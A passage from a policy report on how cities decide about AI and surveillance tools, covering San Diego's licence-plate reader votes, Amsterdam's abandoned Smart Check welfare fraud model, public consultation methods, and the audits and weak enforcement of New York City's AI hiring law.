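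In 2025 Councillor Campillo argued that the policy protected data better than most people in the room did in their own lives, but in 2026 Campillo said that "Public trust is not optional" and demanded an audit. The police replied that the policy allowed them to use the readers to investigate specific allegations of misconduct, and that they had done so in six cases. If the police are right about the policy, the council had approved this use without its members knowing it.

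By noon the next day, all but two of the city's police officers had lost access, and those two were shutting the system down. On Friday, Flock confirmed that it had disconnected its services. The European Commission's enforcement against the largest AI developers has been much slower, though a council cancelling its own contract has a much easier job.

Ending the San Diego system took more than a simple majority because the mayor could have vetoed the decision (Bowen (2026), in *City Council committee votes to end San Diego's use of Flock ALPR*). The mayor promised not to once the council had enough votes to override a veto. Opponents had an easier task in Albany, a small city near Oakland, where Flock's contract was about to expire and the council had only to reject a new one for fewer cameras (Aleksey (2026), in *Flock is out*). The police must win a vote to keep a system when its contract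 expires, but if the contract renews automatically, residents who object must win a vote to end it. I suspect this affects outcomes more than any of the wording about benefits and costs.

### How much councillors know

License plate readers in Oakland made about 638 million records in 2025, or roughly 1.7 million a day, according to the Oakland Observer's reading of the police's annual report. This number helps people judge the intrusion, and nobody outside the police would have it without the ordinance. In June 2026 the city's Privacy Advisory Commission was reviewing the police's reports one tool at a time, including a report on video transmitters that officers hadn't used all year (Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *Meeting Agenda* (2026)).

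San Diego's Privacy Advisory Board has to consider every year whether each surveillance technology's benefits outweigh its costs. In *PAB Review and Recommendation of the San Diego Police Department’s Amended 2025* (2025), the board called this "the most challenging" of its three questions, because it lacked historical data and because the effects on crime are hard to analyse. The police reported that plate readers had assisted in 11 homicide cases. The board asked how many homicides the city has in a year, which the police report hadn't mentioned.

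Even that would only be a start, because detectives might have solved some of those 11 cases without the readers. If they would have solved eight, the benefit is three solved cases. If they would have solved all 11 but more slowly, the benefit is the working days saved. A sound estimate would compare similar cases, or similar neighbourhoods, with and without cameras. San Diego could have planned such a comparison when it chose where to put its 500 cameras, but doing it afterwards is much harder.

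The same memo recommended that the police keep advocacy out of the section describing the technology and respond properly to residents' complaints. It noted that the city has no paid privacy staff, so officers without the relevant training write the reports. The board's members are volunteers.

San Diego's annual review also came late. The council approved the plate readers in 2023 under a law that requires a review every year, but it didn't hold the first one until December 2025, according to OB Rag's *Will San Diego Keep its 500 License Plate Readers Around the City?* (2025). That evening the council approved policies covering 54 technologies after a little more than two hours of its own discussion, an average of under three minutes each, and the plate readers took up much of that time.

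If the two technologies the council dropped in 2026 were among those 54, it has withdrawn about 4% of what it approved. The low rate could mean that most of the tools are harmless, which is plausible for tools such as bomb-disposal robots, or that nobody looked closely at the rest. A random check by an outside expert could show which explanation is right. Such checks would also help with Canada's Level I forms.

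In September 2026 the council of Richmond, another city near Oakland, postponed a vote on license-plate readers and told staff to compile data on whether the cameras solve crimes (Umanzor (2026), in *City council wants proof that license-plate readers solve crimes*). The police warned that the delay could leave them without working cameras by the end of the year, which would be a real harm if the cameras work. This kind of pressure can also lead councils to vote before they look at the evidence.

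### New York discloses without voting

New York City's council, by contrast, never gave itself a veto. A 2017 bill would have required city agencies to publish the source code of their automated decision systems and let people test them with their own data. The council replaced both requirements with a task force, created by Local Law 49 of 2018, to recommend how the city should handle such systems. Its members included city officials, academics and advocates.

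The task force couldn't require agencies to give it information, and the law let them withhold anything that might interfere with police investigations or reveal trade secrets. In April 2019 two academic members, Julia Stoyanovich and Solon Barocas, told a council hearing that the group couldn't make meaningful recommendations without information about real systems. Members also argued at length over what counted as an automated decision system, since the legal definition could arguably include a spreadsheet. Their November 2019 report recommended a central office and general principles but didn't list the systems the city was using. The mayor created the post of algorithms officer.

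I don't think better members would have achieved much more, because New York asked outsiders for advice about systems it wouldn't show them. Reisman and colleagues had proposed that agencies first list their systems and then let outsiders examine them.

The council's next law, the Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology (POST) Act of 2020, at least covered named technologies. The police must publish a draft impact and use policy 90 days before they start using a new tool, and take comments for 45 days. They must consider the comments but don't need anyone's vote to go ahead, so they have little reason to write specific policies. The department's inspector general audits compliance, and found in a 2022 review that the police had covered different tools with a single policy and relied on general language.

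The council has passed several laws since then. One makes agencies report their algorithmic tools every year, another requires bias audits of hiring software, and 2025 amendments to the POST Act require more detail from the police. Late in 2025 it passed the GUARD Act, a package of bills that creates a city office to assess agencies' AI. This arrangement seems to give the review to specialists inside the government, who may catch more technical faults than a council hearing would, but elected members still don't vote on each system.

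### Is an elected vote the most legitimate arrangement?

San Diego's plate reader decisions fare well under the definition of legitimacy used earlier. The council acted under a law, residents spoke for hours, each member's vote is public, and opponents of the 2025 result overturned it within a year. No AI developer's safety committee offers any of this. Residents who lose a vote have some reason to accept the result and take part in the next decision.

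But a vote confers less legitimacy when council members don't know what they are voting on. Axios' *How San Diego gets surveillance tech approved* (2026) explains that the city's departments themselves first decide whether a tool meets the definition of surveillance technology. The police signed a contract for another Flock product, Nova, without the privacy board hearing about it, according to Axios' *San Diego privacy board seeks more police tech oversight* (2026). Departments therefore decide which tools the council and the board can review, even though they have the most to lose from a review.

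Police departments also have a lot of influence over how a council sees the benefits. They collect the crime figures and write the impact reports, and San Diego's chief told councillors that an understaffed force needed license plate readers as a "force multiplier". Before the 2025 vote, the city's own website, Inside San Diego, carried a piece by the mayor headlined *City Council to Hold Annual Review of Highly Effective License Plate Reader*, which called the readers highly effective before the review had taken place. None of this is improper, and elected officials who care about crime will naturally listen to the police. Opponents of the cameras lobbied too, and their coalition filled the chamber, but only the police had the data.

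Elections protect minorities poorly too. Suppose a group makes up a fifth of a city's voters, is spread evenly across nine districts and receives three-quarters of the wrongful stops. It is a minority in every district, so every council member could vote for the system and expect to be re-elected. Undocumented immigrants, who may have the most to fear from plate records, can't vote. Oakland's civil rights finding is supposed to address this, but the same council makes the finding.

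The ordinances also leave out most of the AI systems that cities use on people. Oakland's, for example, probably doesn't cover a welfare fraud model. Its definition of surveillance technology could be read to include any software that analyses electronic information about individuals, but the examples it lists are cameras, face recognition, gunshot detectors and similar tools, and it exempts ordinary fiscal databases. Young, Katell and Krafft (2019), in *Municipal Surveillance Regulation and Algorithmic Accountability*, studied Seattle's ordinance and found that in notable cases city employees hadn't recognised that the surveillance tools they were describing relied on algorithms. If staff overlook algorithms in tools they have to report, a council can't expect them to volunteer AI systems that the ordinance doesn't cover.

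Extending the ordinances to hiring, housing and benefits software would fill the gap, but San Diego struggled to handle 300 tools when it only had to cover surveillance. A council could focus on a dozen systems a year if someone it trusted chose them. Oakland already does something similar. Its commission ranks the city's existing tools by their potential effect on civil liberties, and departments submit those with the greatest potential effect first. Giving the commission its own analyst and access to police data would probably improve the council's votes more than giving the commission a veto.

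## Affected people take part in the decision

An elected council answers to all its voters, but the social costs of an AI system often fall on a small group of them. Some arrangements give that group its own say in the decision, though how much say varies widely. Sherry Arnstein, a planner who had advised the US government on citizen participation, published the classic ranking of its forms in 1969, as a ladder with eight rungs from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top. She put informing and consulting people in the middle and called them tokenism, because officials can listen and then do what they had planned anyway.

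With AI systems, people affected can have roughly four degrees of power:

| Form | What affected people can do | Steps of the judgment they reach |
|---|---|---|
| Being told | Look the system up, then complain | Reopening the decision, if somebody listens |
| Being asked | Point out harms and give their opinion | Describing the effects, sometimes weighing them |
| Sitting on the deciding body | Argue and vote | Weighing, and saying yes or no |
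| Being able to refuse | Stop the system, or keep their own case out of it | Saying yes or no |

The Dutch government's algorithm register informs the public. Anyone can read there that Amsterdam tried out a welfare model with 15 data points, and that an employee checked its results. Most of the arrangements in earlier sections consult people but don't let them decide. AI Now's 2018 framework invites public comments, the GDPR requires organisations to seek people's views "where appropriate", and the privacy boards in US cities can only advise.

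Affected people less often get seats on a body with real power. In the United States, a board must approve most federally funded research on human subjects before it begins, and can reject it. The board needs at least five members, including one who isn't a scientist and one with no other tie to the institution. On a five-member board, the other members can outvote that outsider four to one, and the outsider doesn't have to resemble the people being studied.

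German employees come closest to having a right to refuse an AI system. Their employer may not introduce technology that can monitor their behaviour or performance, such as software that ranks call-centre workers, until the works council they elect agrees. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board with equal numbers from each and a neutral chair decides. Job applicants have no vote for the works council, though, even if a hiring tool rejects them.

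### Welfare recipients in Amsterdam

When somebody applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker reads the application and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements and visit the applicant's home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing a model called Smart Check to take over this initial screening. The fullest account is the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases. It forecast savings of €2.4 million a year and up to 125 fewer residents in debt collection.

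The designers tried hard to be fair. They left out gender and nationality, scored applicants on factors such as assets and earlier benefit claims, and used a type of model that people can interpret. The city's data protection officer, a municipal commission on personal data and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved.

Amsterdam's Participation Council advised the city to stop its plan to use an algorithm to look for fraud in benefit applications. The council had up to 15 members, who were benefit recipients and people from groups that represent them. City staff first presented the plan in autumn 2021, and the council gave its advice after two more meetings. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research site, the council thought it discriminatory to treat age as a sign of fraud. It also thought that processing so much personal data was disproportionate, since only about 3% of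 applications were fraudulent, and that the city was using algorithms on its residents without democratic control.

The city treated this advice as a list of faults to fix. It removed age and some other variables, took more care over personal data and continued the project. The council had changed the design, but officials still weighed the benefits against the social costs and decided whether to go ahead. Elected city councillors had even less say. One of them, Elisabeth IJmker, found out about the project in March 2023, the month the city had planned to start the pilot.

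By then the model had failed one test. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, staff ran it on about a year of recent applications and had experts recheck the ones it flagged. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The city also tested its own caseworkers, which governments rarely do. They instead wrongly flagged more women and more Dutch citizens. The team then gave some past cases more weight in the training data and others less, until the gap between nationalities nearly closed.

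Whether the gap had closed depended on how the city measured it. The city used the share of each group that was wrongly flagged, which for the first model was 17.7% of non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of Dutch ones. If it had instead used the share of flags that were wrong, the same model would have been harder on Dutch citizens, at 39.6% compared with 33.3% for other people. If one group really does make more errors than another, narrowing the gap on the first measure will generally widen it on the second. Officials chose the first measure because they wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. That was a decision about whose harm counts and how, and welfare recipients are at least as well placed to make it as data scientists.

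In the pilot, which ended in August 2023, Smart Check scored nearly 1,600 real applications. Bias reappeared in the opposite direction, with women now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch citizens more likely than non-citizens. The model also flagged more people for investigation than caseworkers had, and was barely better at identifying those who warranted it.

According to the city's research site, the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and the analysis of bias was inconclusive. This is hard to reconcile with the account from Lighthouse Reports, which is easier to check because Lighthouse designed its own tests, had the city run them on the real data, and published the code and the totals. Lighthouse also offers an explanation for the extra investigations. More than half of the cases in the training data had deserved investigation,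 whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people, so the score that triggered a flag was probably too low. Raising it would have reduced the number of investigations, but wouldn't necessarily have removed the bias.

Smart Check's project staff wanted another twelve months, but in November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the project. He later said that a pilot showing "enormous bias" would have been very difficult to justify. The city council agreed in April 2024. The city puts the cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. If the forecast savings had been right, Smart Check would have paid for itself in under three months, which helps explain why officials persisted.

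The benefit recipients rightly rejected the project 20 months before the alderman did. They were right that the model might discriminate, although the worry had mostly been about migrants, and in the pilot the model wrongly flagged more Dutch citizens. The project stopped because the model failed a bias test and ignoring the result would have been politically difficult. A veto in March 2022 would have saved a good part of the money, but the city might not have learned how its caseworkers behaved, because the comparison with them came out of building the model.

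Those caseworkers now do the first screening again. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, said stopping it was "a bit like no decision", because the old process is biased too. The city has promised a report on human bias but has postponed it several times. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, agreed that the old process discriminated. She would have preferred the city to work on the cost of living and on its distrust of claimants. The council has not existed since 2024.

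### Tents and vans in San José

In July 2023 the city council of San José, California, told staff to study whether cameras could help enforce a 72-hour parking limit. From that December a city car with cameras drove through one district, and four companies used its footage to train software to detect potholes, dumped rubbish and vehicles that people might be living in. *Governing* reported that the software might later detect tents too. City officials hoped to connect homeless people with services, while advocates expected the city to clear more camps and impound more vans. The same output could serve either purpose, so the software's social cost depended on which department received it. Under the City of San José's *Data Usage Protocols & Public Comment*, the police could not monitor the cameras but could ask for stored footage.

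*The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Young and Kneese, 2025) describes an impact assessment that Data & Society and the city's privacy office worked on together during the pilot. Many of the residents who took part worked for immigrant rights, and the city contacted homeless people's organisations directly. Participants asked whether the city would use the detections to punish people or to house them, and why it wasn't doing more about high rents and long waiting lists for shelter. Staff were supposed to have the answers before deciding whether to use the technology more widely.

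Before the assessment was finished, the Guardian ran a front-page article about the pilot that raised many of the same concerns and drew a fierce public reaction. The city shifted its focus from detecting tents and lived-in vehicles to road safety, which residents had named as a priority during the assessment. Young and Kneese credit the newspaper more than their own project for this change. They are probably right, since they had every reason to claim the credit themselves.

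The city may also have dropped the detection of lived-in vehicles because the software did it poorly. The US Department of Transportation's *Road Safety Conditions Pilot in California Using Computer Vision and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) summarises the city's own report, which put accuracy at 97% for potholes and 12.5% for lived-in vehicles. According to the same summary, the city removed tent detection because of limited capacity and privacy concerns, so the residents' objections may have been one reason among several.

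It is also unclear how much the city dropped. *San José AI Road Safety Pilot Data Shows 97% Accuracy* (2025), a City of San José press release from that September, still listed lived-in vehicles among the things the system could spot, though it may have been describing the first phase. A related worry was that the rubbish detector would mistake a camp for litter. If it does, a crew could turn up to clear somebody's home even though nobody has set the software to look for tents.

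The city consulted different people about the second phase. Arias, of US Ignite, a non-profit that supports the project, reports that the city held two webinars in February 2025, aimed at groups such as bicycle clubs, and ran an information table at a street festival in June. Survey respondents were comfortable with the AI as long as humans oversaw it. The city gave more attention to bike lanes as a result, and it blurs faces in response to privacy concerns. Cyclists were a sensible group to ask if tents and vans really are off the list, but if they aren't, the people living in them have the most to lose and probably weren't at the webinars.

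### Patients and medical images in England

Companies that build diagnostic AI need scans to train it, and the National Health Service (NHS) has many. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research institute, found that patients could have more influence when companies seek access to these scans. Its *Algorithmic impact assessment* (2022) sets out a process for anyone who wants images from a proposed National Medical Imaging Platform.

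Applicants for access to images first complete a written exercise on how their system might affect people, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Algorithmic impact assessment user guide* (2022). They then discuss the project with patients and other members of the public at a workshop. A data access committee considers the assessment when deciding whether to grant access. The assessment becomes public, and the applicants keep it up to date.

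The patients still only advise, but they do so before the committee decides and before the company has spent years on a product. The committee can also enforce a refusal by withholding the images. The main weakness of this process is that a company with another source of scans can skip it. The committee also rules only on access to data, so a hospital that later buys the product decides for itself whether to use it.

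The NHS tried the process out. Slides from the NHS AI Lab describe a trial due to start in spring 2022, and the NHS Transformation Directorate's *Governing the use of data for AI* gives the National Covid-19 Chest Imaging Database as an example of the data collections involved. The design is good, but the NHS doesn't seem to have published how many applicants went through the process or whether a workshop ever changed or stopped a project.

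### Citizens' juries

A citizens' jury is made up of a small cross-section of the public rather than the people affected. Its members hear from experts for several days and then answer a set question. In 2019 the UK's data protection regulator and a health research centre in Manchester ran two five-day juries on AI, each with 18 people chosen to reflect the wider population. Jurors chose between more accurate systems that gave no explanation for their results and less accurate ones that did. They favoured accuracy for diagnosing strokes and matching kidney donors to patients. For hiring and criminal justice, they valued explanations at least as much as accuracy.

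The regulator said in its guidance the following year that the explanation people need depends on the setting, which is roughly what the juries had found. The Citizens' Biometrics Council, with 50 members, had less effect. In 2021 it called for new laws and independent oversight of technologies such as facial recognition, but the Ada Lovelace Institute, which had convened it, had no power to change the law. In December 2025 the UK government began consulting on a new legal framework for police use of facial recognition. An authority may be more likely to follow a jury it set up itself, on a question where it could accept any answer.

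People's views seem to change during these exercises, and the direction may depend on the material. In 2023, Meta and Stanford University surveyed 1,545 people in four countries before and after a weekend of discussion about AI chatbots, and participants on the whole became more positive about AI. Johnson and Heidari's students, who filled in forms about possible harms, became more worried. Whoever writes the briefing papers for a jury on welfare software could therefore have a lot of influence over its verdict.

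Juries are also a poor way to hear from a minority. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) describes surveys in which more than 3,200 people in the United States and Britain chose between waiting, say, eight weeks for a human to decide a benefit claim and getting a faster AI decision with a 5% to 30% higher risk of wrongful rejection. Benefit recipients were clearly more sceptical of the AI than other people. They also understood the views of non-recipients fairly well by comparison, while non-recipients overestimated how much recipients would trust the AI, even when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses.

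About a fifth of the American sample received benefits. A jury of 18 drawn at random from such a population would include three or four recipients on average, and about one jury in ten would include at most one. The surveys suggest that the other jurors would misjudge recipients' views.

### Who counts, and who does the work

A welfare office that wants to involve the people its fraud model affects has to decide who they are. The 400 honest applicants who would be wrongly investigated have the strongest claim to take part, but nobody can identify them in advance. People who don't apply because they fear the checks won't be on any mailing list, though food banks and debt advisers could help the office find them. Taxpayers are affected too. The office can't include everyone, but it can choose participants based on who bears the harm and publish a list of the groups it failed to reach.

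The people with the most at stake can usually least afford to do the work of taking part unpaid. *Come to us first* (2024) draws on interviews with 16 members of community organisations that had worked with AI teams. They had contributed a lot of labour and ideas, but the goals of the AI teams and other partners often took priority over theirs, and only two of the 14 projects were deployed.

Paying people would answer part of this complaint. Data & Society's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Toolkit* (2026), written for city staff, calls for two 90-minute sessions with each community organisation. Its list of what the city should provide includes gift cards for participants, a fee for the organisation, interpreters, snacks and childcare. If the welfare office did this with five groups of 15 people, paying participants €25 an hour would cost €5,625. With €1,000 for each organisation and €4,000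 for rooms, interpreters and childcare, the total would be €14,625, less than 3% of what Amsterdam spent on Smart Check.

### Consultation as cover

Arnstein's complaint about tokenism applies to Amsterdam. According to the conclusion on the city's research site, citizen participation "played a crucial role" in developing Smart Check, and the advice did remove some bad variables. But the council had asked the city to stop, and it withdrew when the city continued. An official who reads only the conclusion could take the project as a model of how to involve people. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, said it had used every responsible-AI tool and still continued with "something that is fundamentally a bad idea".

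Data & Society's partners in San José pointed out that assessments can help prevent a public backlash, which gives a city a reason to hold them. But a city that mainly wants to avoid a backlash has less reason to hold an assessment that might end in a refusal. Data & Society's *Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab*, which sums up its first three trials, warns that assessments could slide into "symbolism" unless someone has committed to act on the findings. It also found that people without technical training spotted risks that technical audits would miss, such as the criminalisation of homelessness.

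Timing is one test of whether a consultation is genuine. Amsterdam started designing Smart Check in 2019 and presented it to benefit recipients in 2021, when the question was already how to build the model. The toolkit recommends consulting people while a city is still defining the problem. At that stage somebody might have suggested, as de Zwart did later, searching for people who are entitled to welfare and haven't applied. Another test is whether the office publishes the advice in the advisers' own words, with a reply to each objection. Canada's questionnaire awards points for consultation, but it would be hard to tell a department that ignored the people it consulted from one that listened.

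### Should they have a veto?

Paul de Koning, who managed the Smart Check pilot, doubted that the whole Participation Council would ever have accepted the model, because there was "too much emotion" in the group. If he was right, a veto would have let 15 people with fixed views block a system for a whole city. The survey results make it less likely that the council's views differed from those of other recipients, although nobody asked recipients in Amsterdam.

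A veto can also harm people who have no part in the decision. In the first example in this report, a welfare office checked 1,000 applications at random and then considered software that would catch 90 more frauds. The software would have raised the number of checks on honest people in one district from about 194 to 440 and lowered it in the rest of the city from 776 to 440. A veto by the district would spare its own residents 246 needless checks and leave 336 more for everybody else. Its residents would have good reason to use the veto, and the people it harmed might never hear about it.

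Letting each person refuse works no better for software that checks welfare applicants for fraud. A patient can turn down an implant without affecting anyone else, but if welfare applicants could opt out of the software and be checked at random instead, the dishonest ones would, because a random check is much less likely to catch them.

The German arrangement deals with part of this problem, because the conciliation board can overrule a works council that refuses everything. A city could do something similar by letting a panel of affected people suspend a project for, say, six months, after which the elected council would have to consider the panel's objections and the department's reply, then vote. Suspending a good system would delay its benefits. In the case of Smart Check, a suspension would have forced officials to defend the project to the city council in 2022 and to justify searching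 every applicant's data when about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The councillors might still have approved it, but they would have known about the project a year before its pilot was due to start.

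## Independent auditors and expert panels

Benefit recipients in Amsterdam could object to the welfare model but couldn't test it, and councillors who vote on licence plate readers depend on the police for their figures. Independent experts can help with both problems. Some audit a system by measuring its results with a set method. Others sit on panels that read a proposal or a safety report and give an opinion. The longest trial of compulsory audits is in New York City, where employers that use AI to choose staff have needed one since July 2023.

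### New York's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 covers "automated employment decision tools", such as software that scores CVs or ranks recorded interviews. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, employers and employment agencies can't use such a tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year and they have published information about the audit and notified the candidates. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

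The auditor can't have a financial stake in the employer or the result, but the employer chooses and pays the auditor. The employer usually rents the tool from a developer, so both the employer and the auditor may be unable to see how the tool works internally or what data it was trained on.

The audit itself is mostly arithmetic. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for jobs, and the tool puts forward 400 of the men and 280 of the women. The selection rates are 40% and 28%. The auditor divides each group's rate by the rate of the most successful group:

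impact ratio for women = 28% ÷ 40% = 0.70.

The men's ratio is 1. The auditor does the same for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations, such as Black women.

US employment lawyers compare such ratios with the four-fifths rule, a federal rule of thumb that treats a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination. This tool would reach 0.8 if it put forward 40 more women. It would also reach 0.8 if it put forward 50 fewer men and the same number of women, since 28% ÷ 35% is 0.8.

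When a tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median. This can hide a disparity among the top scorers. Suppose 520 of 1,000 men and 480 of 1,000 women score above the median, a ratio of 0.92, which is close to parity. The employer could publish that ratio even if it interviewed only the 200 highest scorers and 140 of them were men. In that case, 6% of the women and 14% of the men would get interviews, a ratio of 0.43.

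### No pass mark and no benefits

An employer whose audit shows a ratio of 0.70 can publish the result and keep using the tool, because Local Law 144 doesn't set a minimum ratio or require the employer to fix anything. Other discrimination laws still apply, but the department that enforces the audit rule doesn't enforce them.

The audit also doesn't measure benefits. A tool that picked candidates by coin toss would get a nearly perfect ratio, close to 1, for every large group, but it would be useless to the employer and unfair to the best applicants. A tool that found excellent nurses but had a ratio of 0.75 would look much worse. Weighing the benefits against the social costs requires knowing whether people with high scores do the job better than people with low scores, and auditors don't have to check this.

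The audit also addresses only part of the social costs, since it covers sex, race and ethnicity but not age or disability. Auditors can leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, because a handful of applicants can produce extreme ratios. This is statistically sound, but it means that a tool with 10,000 applicants could reject all 150 Native American candidates without the published table including a ratio for them.

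The original plan relied on publicity. Applicants would see the ratios and avoid employers with bad ones, and employers would then demand fairer tools. This can happen only if most employers with such tools publish their ratios.

### How the definition got narrower

The first version of the law, which council member Laurie Cumbo sponsored in 2020, would have barred developers from selling unaudited tools in the city. The version the council passed in late 2021 made employers responsible for the audits instead. It covered tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion in employment decisions. That wording sounds broad, since most recruiters who look at a score before deciding whom to call would say that it assisted them.

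The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection then had to write the detailed rules. According to CIO Dive, it published a draft in September 2022, held a hearing in November, revised the draft in December, held another hearing in January 2023 and changed the text again before adopting it. The law firm Fisher Phillips reported that so many people commented that the department postponed enforcement from 1 January to 15 April to fit in the second hearing. It later postponed enforcement again, to 5 July.

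Under the final rules, a tool "substantially assists" only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other single factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached by other means. The September draft also covered using the output to modify such a conclusion, but the department removed that use.

An employer that gives the tool's score 40% of the weight, and the CV and interview 30% each, needs an audit. If it changes the weights to 30%, 35% and 35%, it doesn't need one, although the software and the applicants are the same and most applicants will get the same result. The weights may exist only in a recruiter's head, and nobody outside the company can check them.

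Employers and software companies had pushed for a lighter law. BSA, a trade group whose members include Microsoft and Workday, told the city that independent audits weren't feasible because auditing AI was such a new business. Alexandra Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, told the New York Times that the city had watered the law down. In the second round of comments, researchers at Data & Society stressed in their *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* that employers had to account for how tools treat the people who actually apply.

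Business groups clearly got a narrow law, but it's hard to tell from the public record how much of that came from their lobbying at the hearings and how much the department would have written anyway. The three-part test was already in the first draft, before either hearing. In the last round, the department also widened a different definition by dropping a technical condition about how developers had refined their models.

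### Students go looking for audits

Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked how many employers had published anything. In autumn 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to thirty minutes on each, roughly as long as a determined applicant might. The research team then checked the students' findings and wrote to the employers to ask about anything it had missed.

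| | Employers | Audit reports | Notices to candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had published both documents. The students often ran out of time after clicking through 17 to 19 pages, and struggled to tell the bias audits from diversity statements, privacy notices and financial audits.

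The study can't show that any of the 373 employers with no audit on their websites broke the law. An employer may not use such a tool, may use one without knowing about the law, or may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition. It may still be looking for an auditor, or have an audit that it won't publish. It may notify candidates by email, or have put the documents somewhere the students didn't find. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because the evidence is the same whether an employer is exempt or breaking the law.

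If the law covered only 10 of the 373 employers that had published no audit, then 18 of 28 covered employers, or 64%, had published one. If it covered 300 of them, the figure would be under 6%. What the students saw is consistent with both. When the team wrote to employers, 26 replied, and 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York.

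The sample is mostly limited to companies that hire Cornell graduates, and the students searched only a few months after enforcement began. They also didn't submit applications, so they couldn't see notices that employers send afterwards.

The published audits were suspiciously good, with only nine of their 386 ratios below 0.8. In a companion study, people who work in the audit industry said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below 0.8. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit but didn't post it. Another employer had taken down a report with two ratios below 0.8 before the students started, though it may have stopped using the tool.

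*Null Compliance* offers a plausible explanation for why employers don't publish their ratios. Publishing a bad ratio breaks no city rule, but it could help a rejected applicant sue. Suppose, using invented figures, that publishing a ratio of 0.70 adds a 5% chance of a lawsuit costing $1 million, an expected cost of $50,000. The maximum fine for not publishing is about $547,500 a year, if the city counts one violation a day. Not publishing is then cheaper unless the employer sees more than a 9% chance of paying that fine in full. The federal government has since told its agencies to stop pursuing this kind of discrimination case, so the threat now comes mainly from private lawsuits.

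A minimum ratio would change this calculation less than it might seem, because a company with a bad audit would have even more reason to hide it. It would help more to require every employer above a certain size to file a short statement, even if only to say that it doesn't use such a tool, because a false statement is easier to punish than silence.

### The Comptroller checks the city's work

The New York State Comptroller, an elected official who audits public bodies, reviewed New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. In a report published on 2 December 2025, the Comptroller found enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

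New York City relied on complaints to enforce Local Law 144 and had received two in two years (Hoodline, *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog*, 2026). When the auditors made test complaints through 311, the city's information line, three-quarters of their calls were misdirected. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law.

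Misrouted calls can't fully explain why there were so few complaints. Even if everyone complained by phone and their calls were misrouted as often as the auditors' were, two complaints would mean only about eight attempts. It's more likely that few rejected applicants knew that software had scored them or that the city had a law about it.

The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found a problem at one. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems, some of them with the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and the public disclosure of results. A company can have several problems, so this doesn't show that 17 of the 32 broke the law, and nobody has proved any of the potential violations. But missing at least 16 of them is a poor result for a regulator. The Comptroller found that the department had used neither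 its own enforcement workbook nor the city's technology office in its reviews.

All 32 companies came from lists that Cornell researchers and the ACLU had made of employers with published audits, so the city inspected only companies that had at least tried to comply. Companies that published nothing would probably have done worse.

The department replied that it had seen no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it lacked the resources to go beyond complaints. The first point is true, but two complaints and 32 volunteers couldn't have produced such evidence. The department fully accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of an eleventh. It agreed to fix the complaint line, train its staff, track when audits are due and ask for demonstrations of tools. It declined to research why it gets so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without them,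 and agreed to look into only some of the problems the Comptroller had found. Timko and Schmidt note that the law allows proactive enforcement, whereas Wright and colleagues had read it as leaving the department dependent on complaints. Whichever reading is right, the department seems to have preferred to rely on complaints.

### New York in 2026

The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the FTC. Before his appointment, department officials testified to the council that they took an "education-first approach" to Local Law 144. Levine is more combative. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) lists a settlement of more than $5 million with food delivery platforms, a lawsuit to shut down a delivery company, and a judgment of over $2.2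 million in penalties against an employment agency that charged job seekers illegal fees. The list runs to April and includes no action concerning Local Law 144.

By November the firm's competitors were telling clients to prepare. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) lists algorithmic decision-making as one of the department's main areas of scrutiny and advises companies to inventory their hiring tools. The department also has more money and staff and a new research and analytics division. In October, Levine's strategy for AI was to enforce existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. The city doesn't appear to have announced a fine under the hiring law yet.

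In May, council member Julie Won introduced a bill that would create an office inside the department to take complaints about AI and recommend enforcement. The bill is still in committee, according to intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 919* (2026). New York City Council's *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) orders a study of how hiring tools and other algorithms affect city employees. The study does not cover private companies, where most job applicants are.

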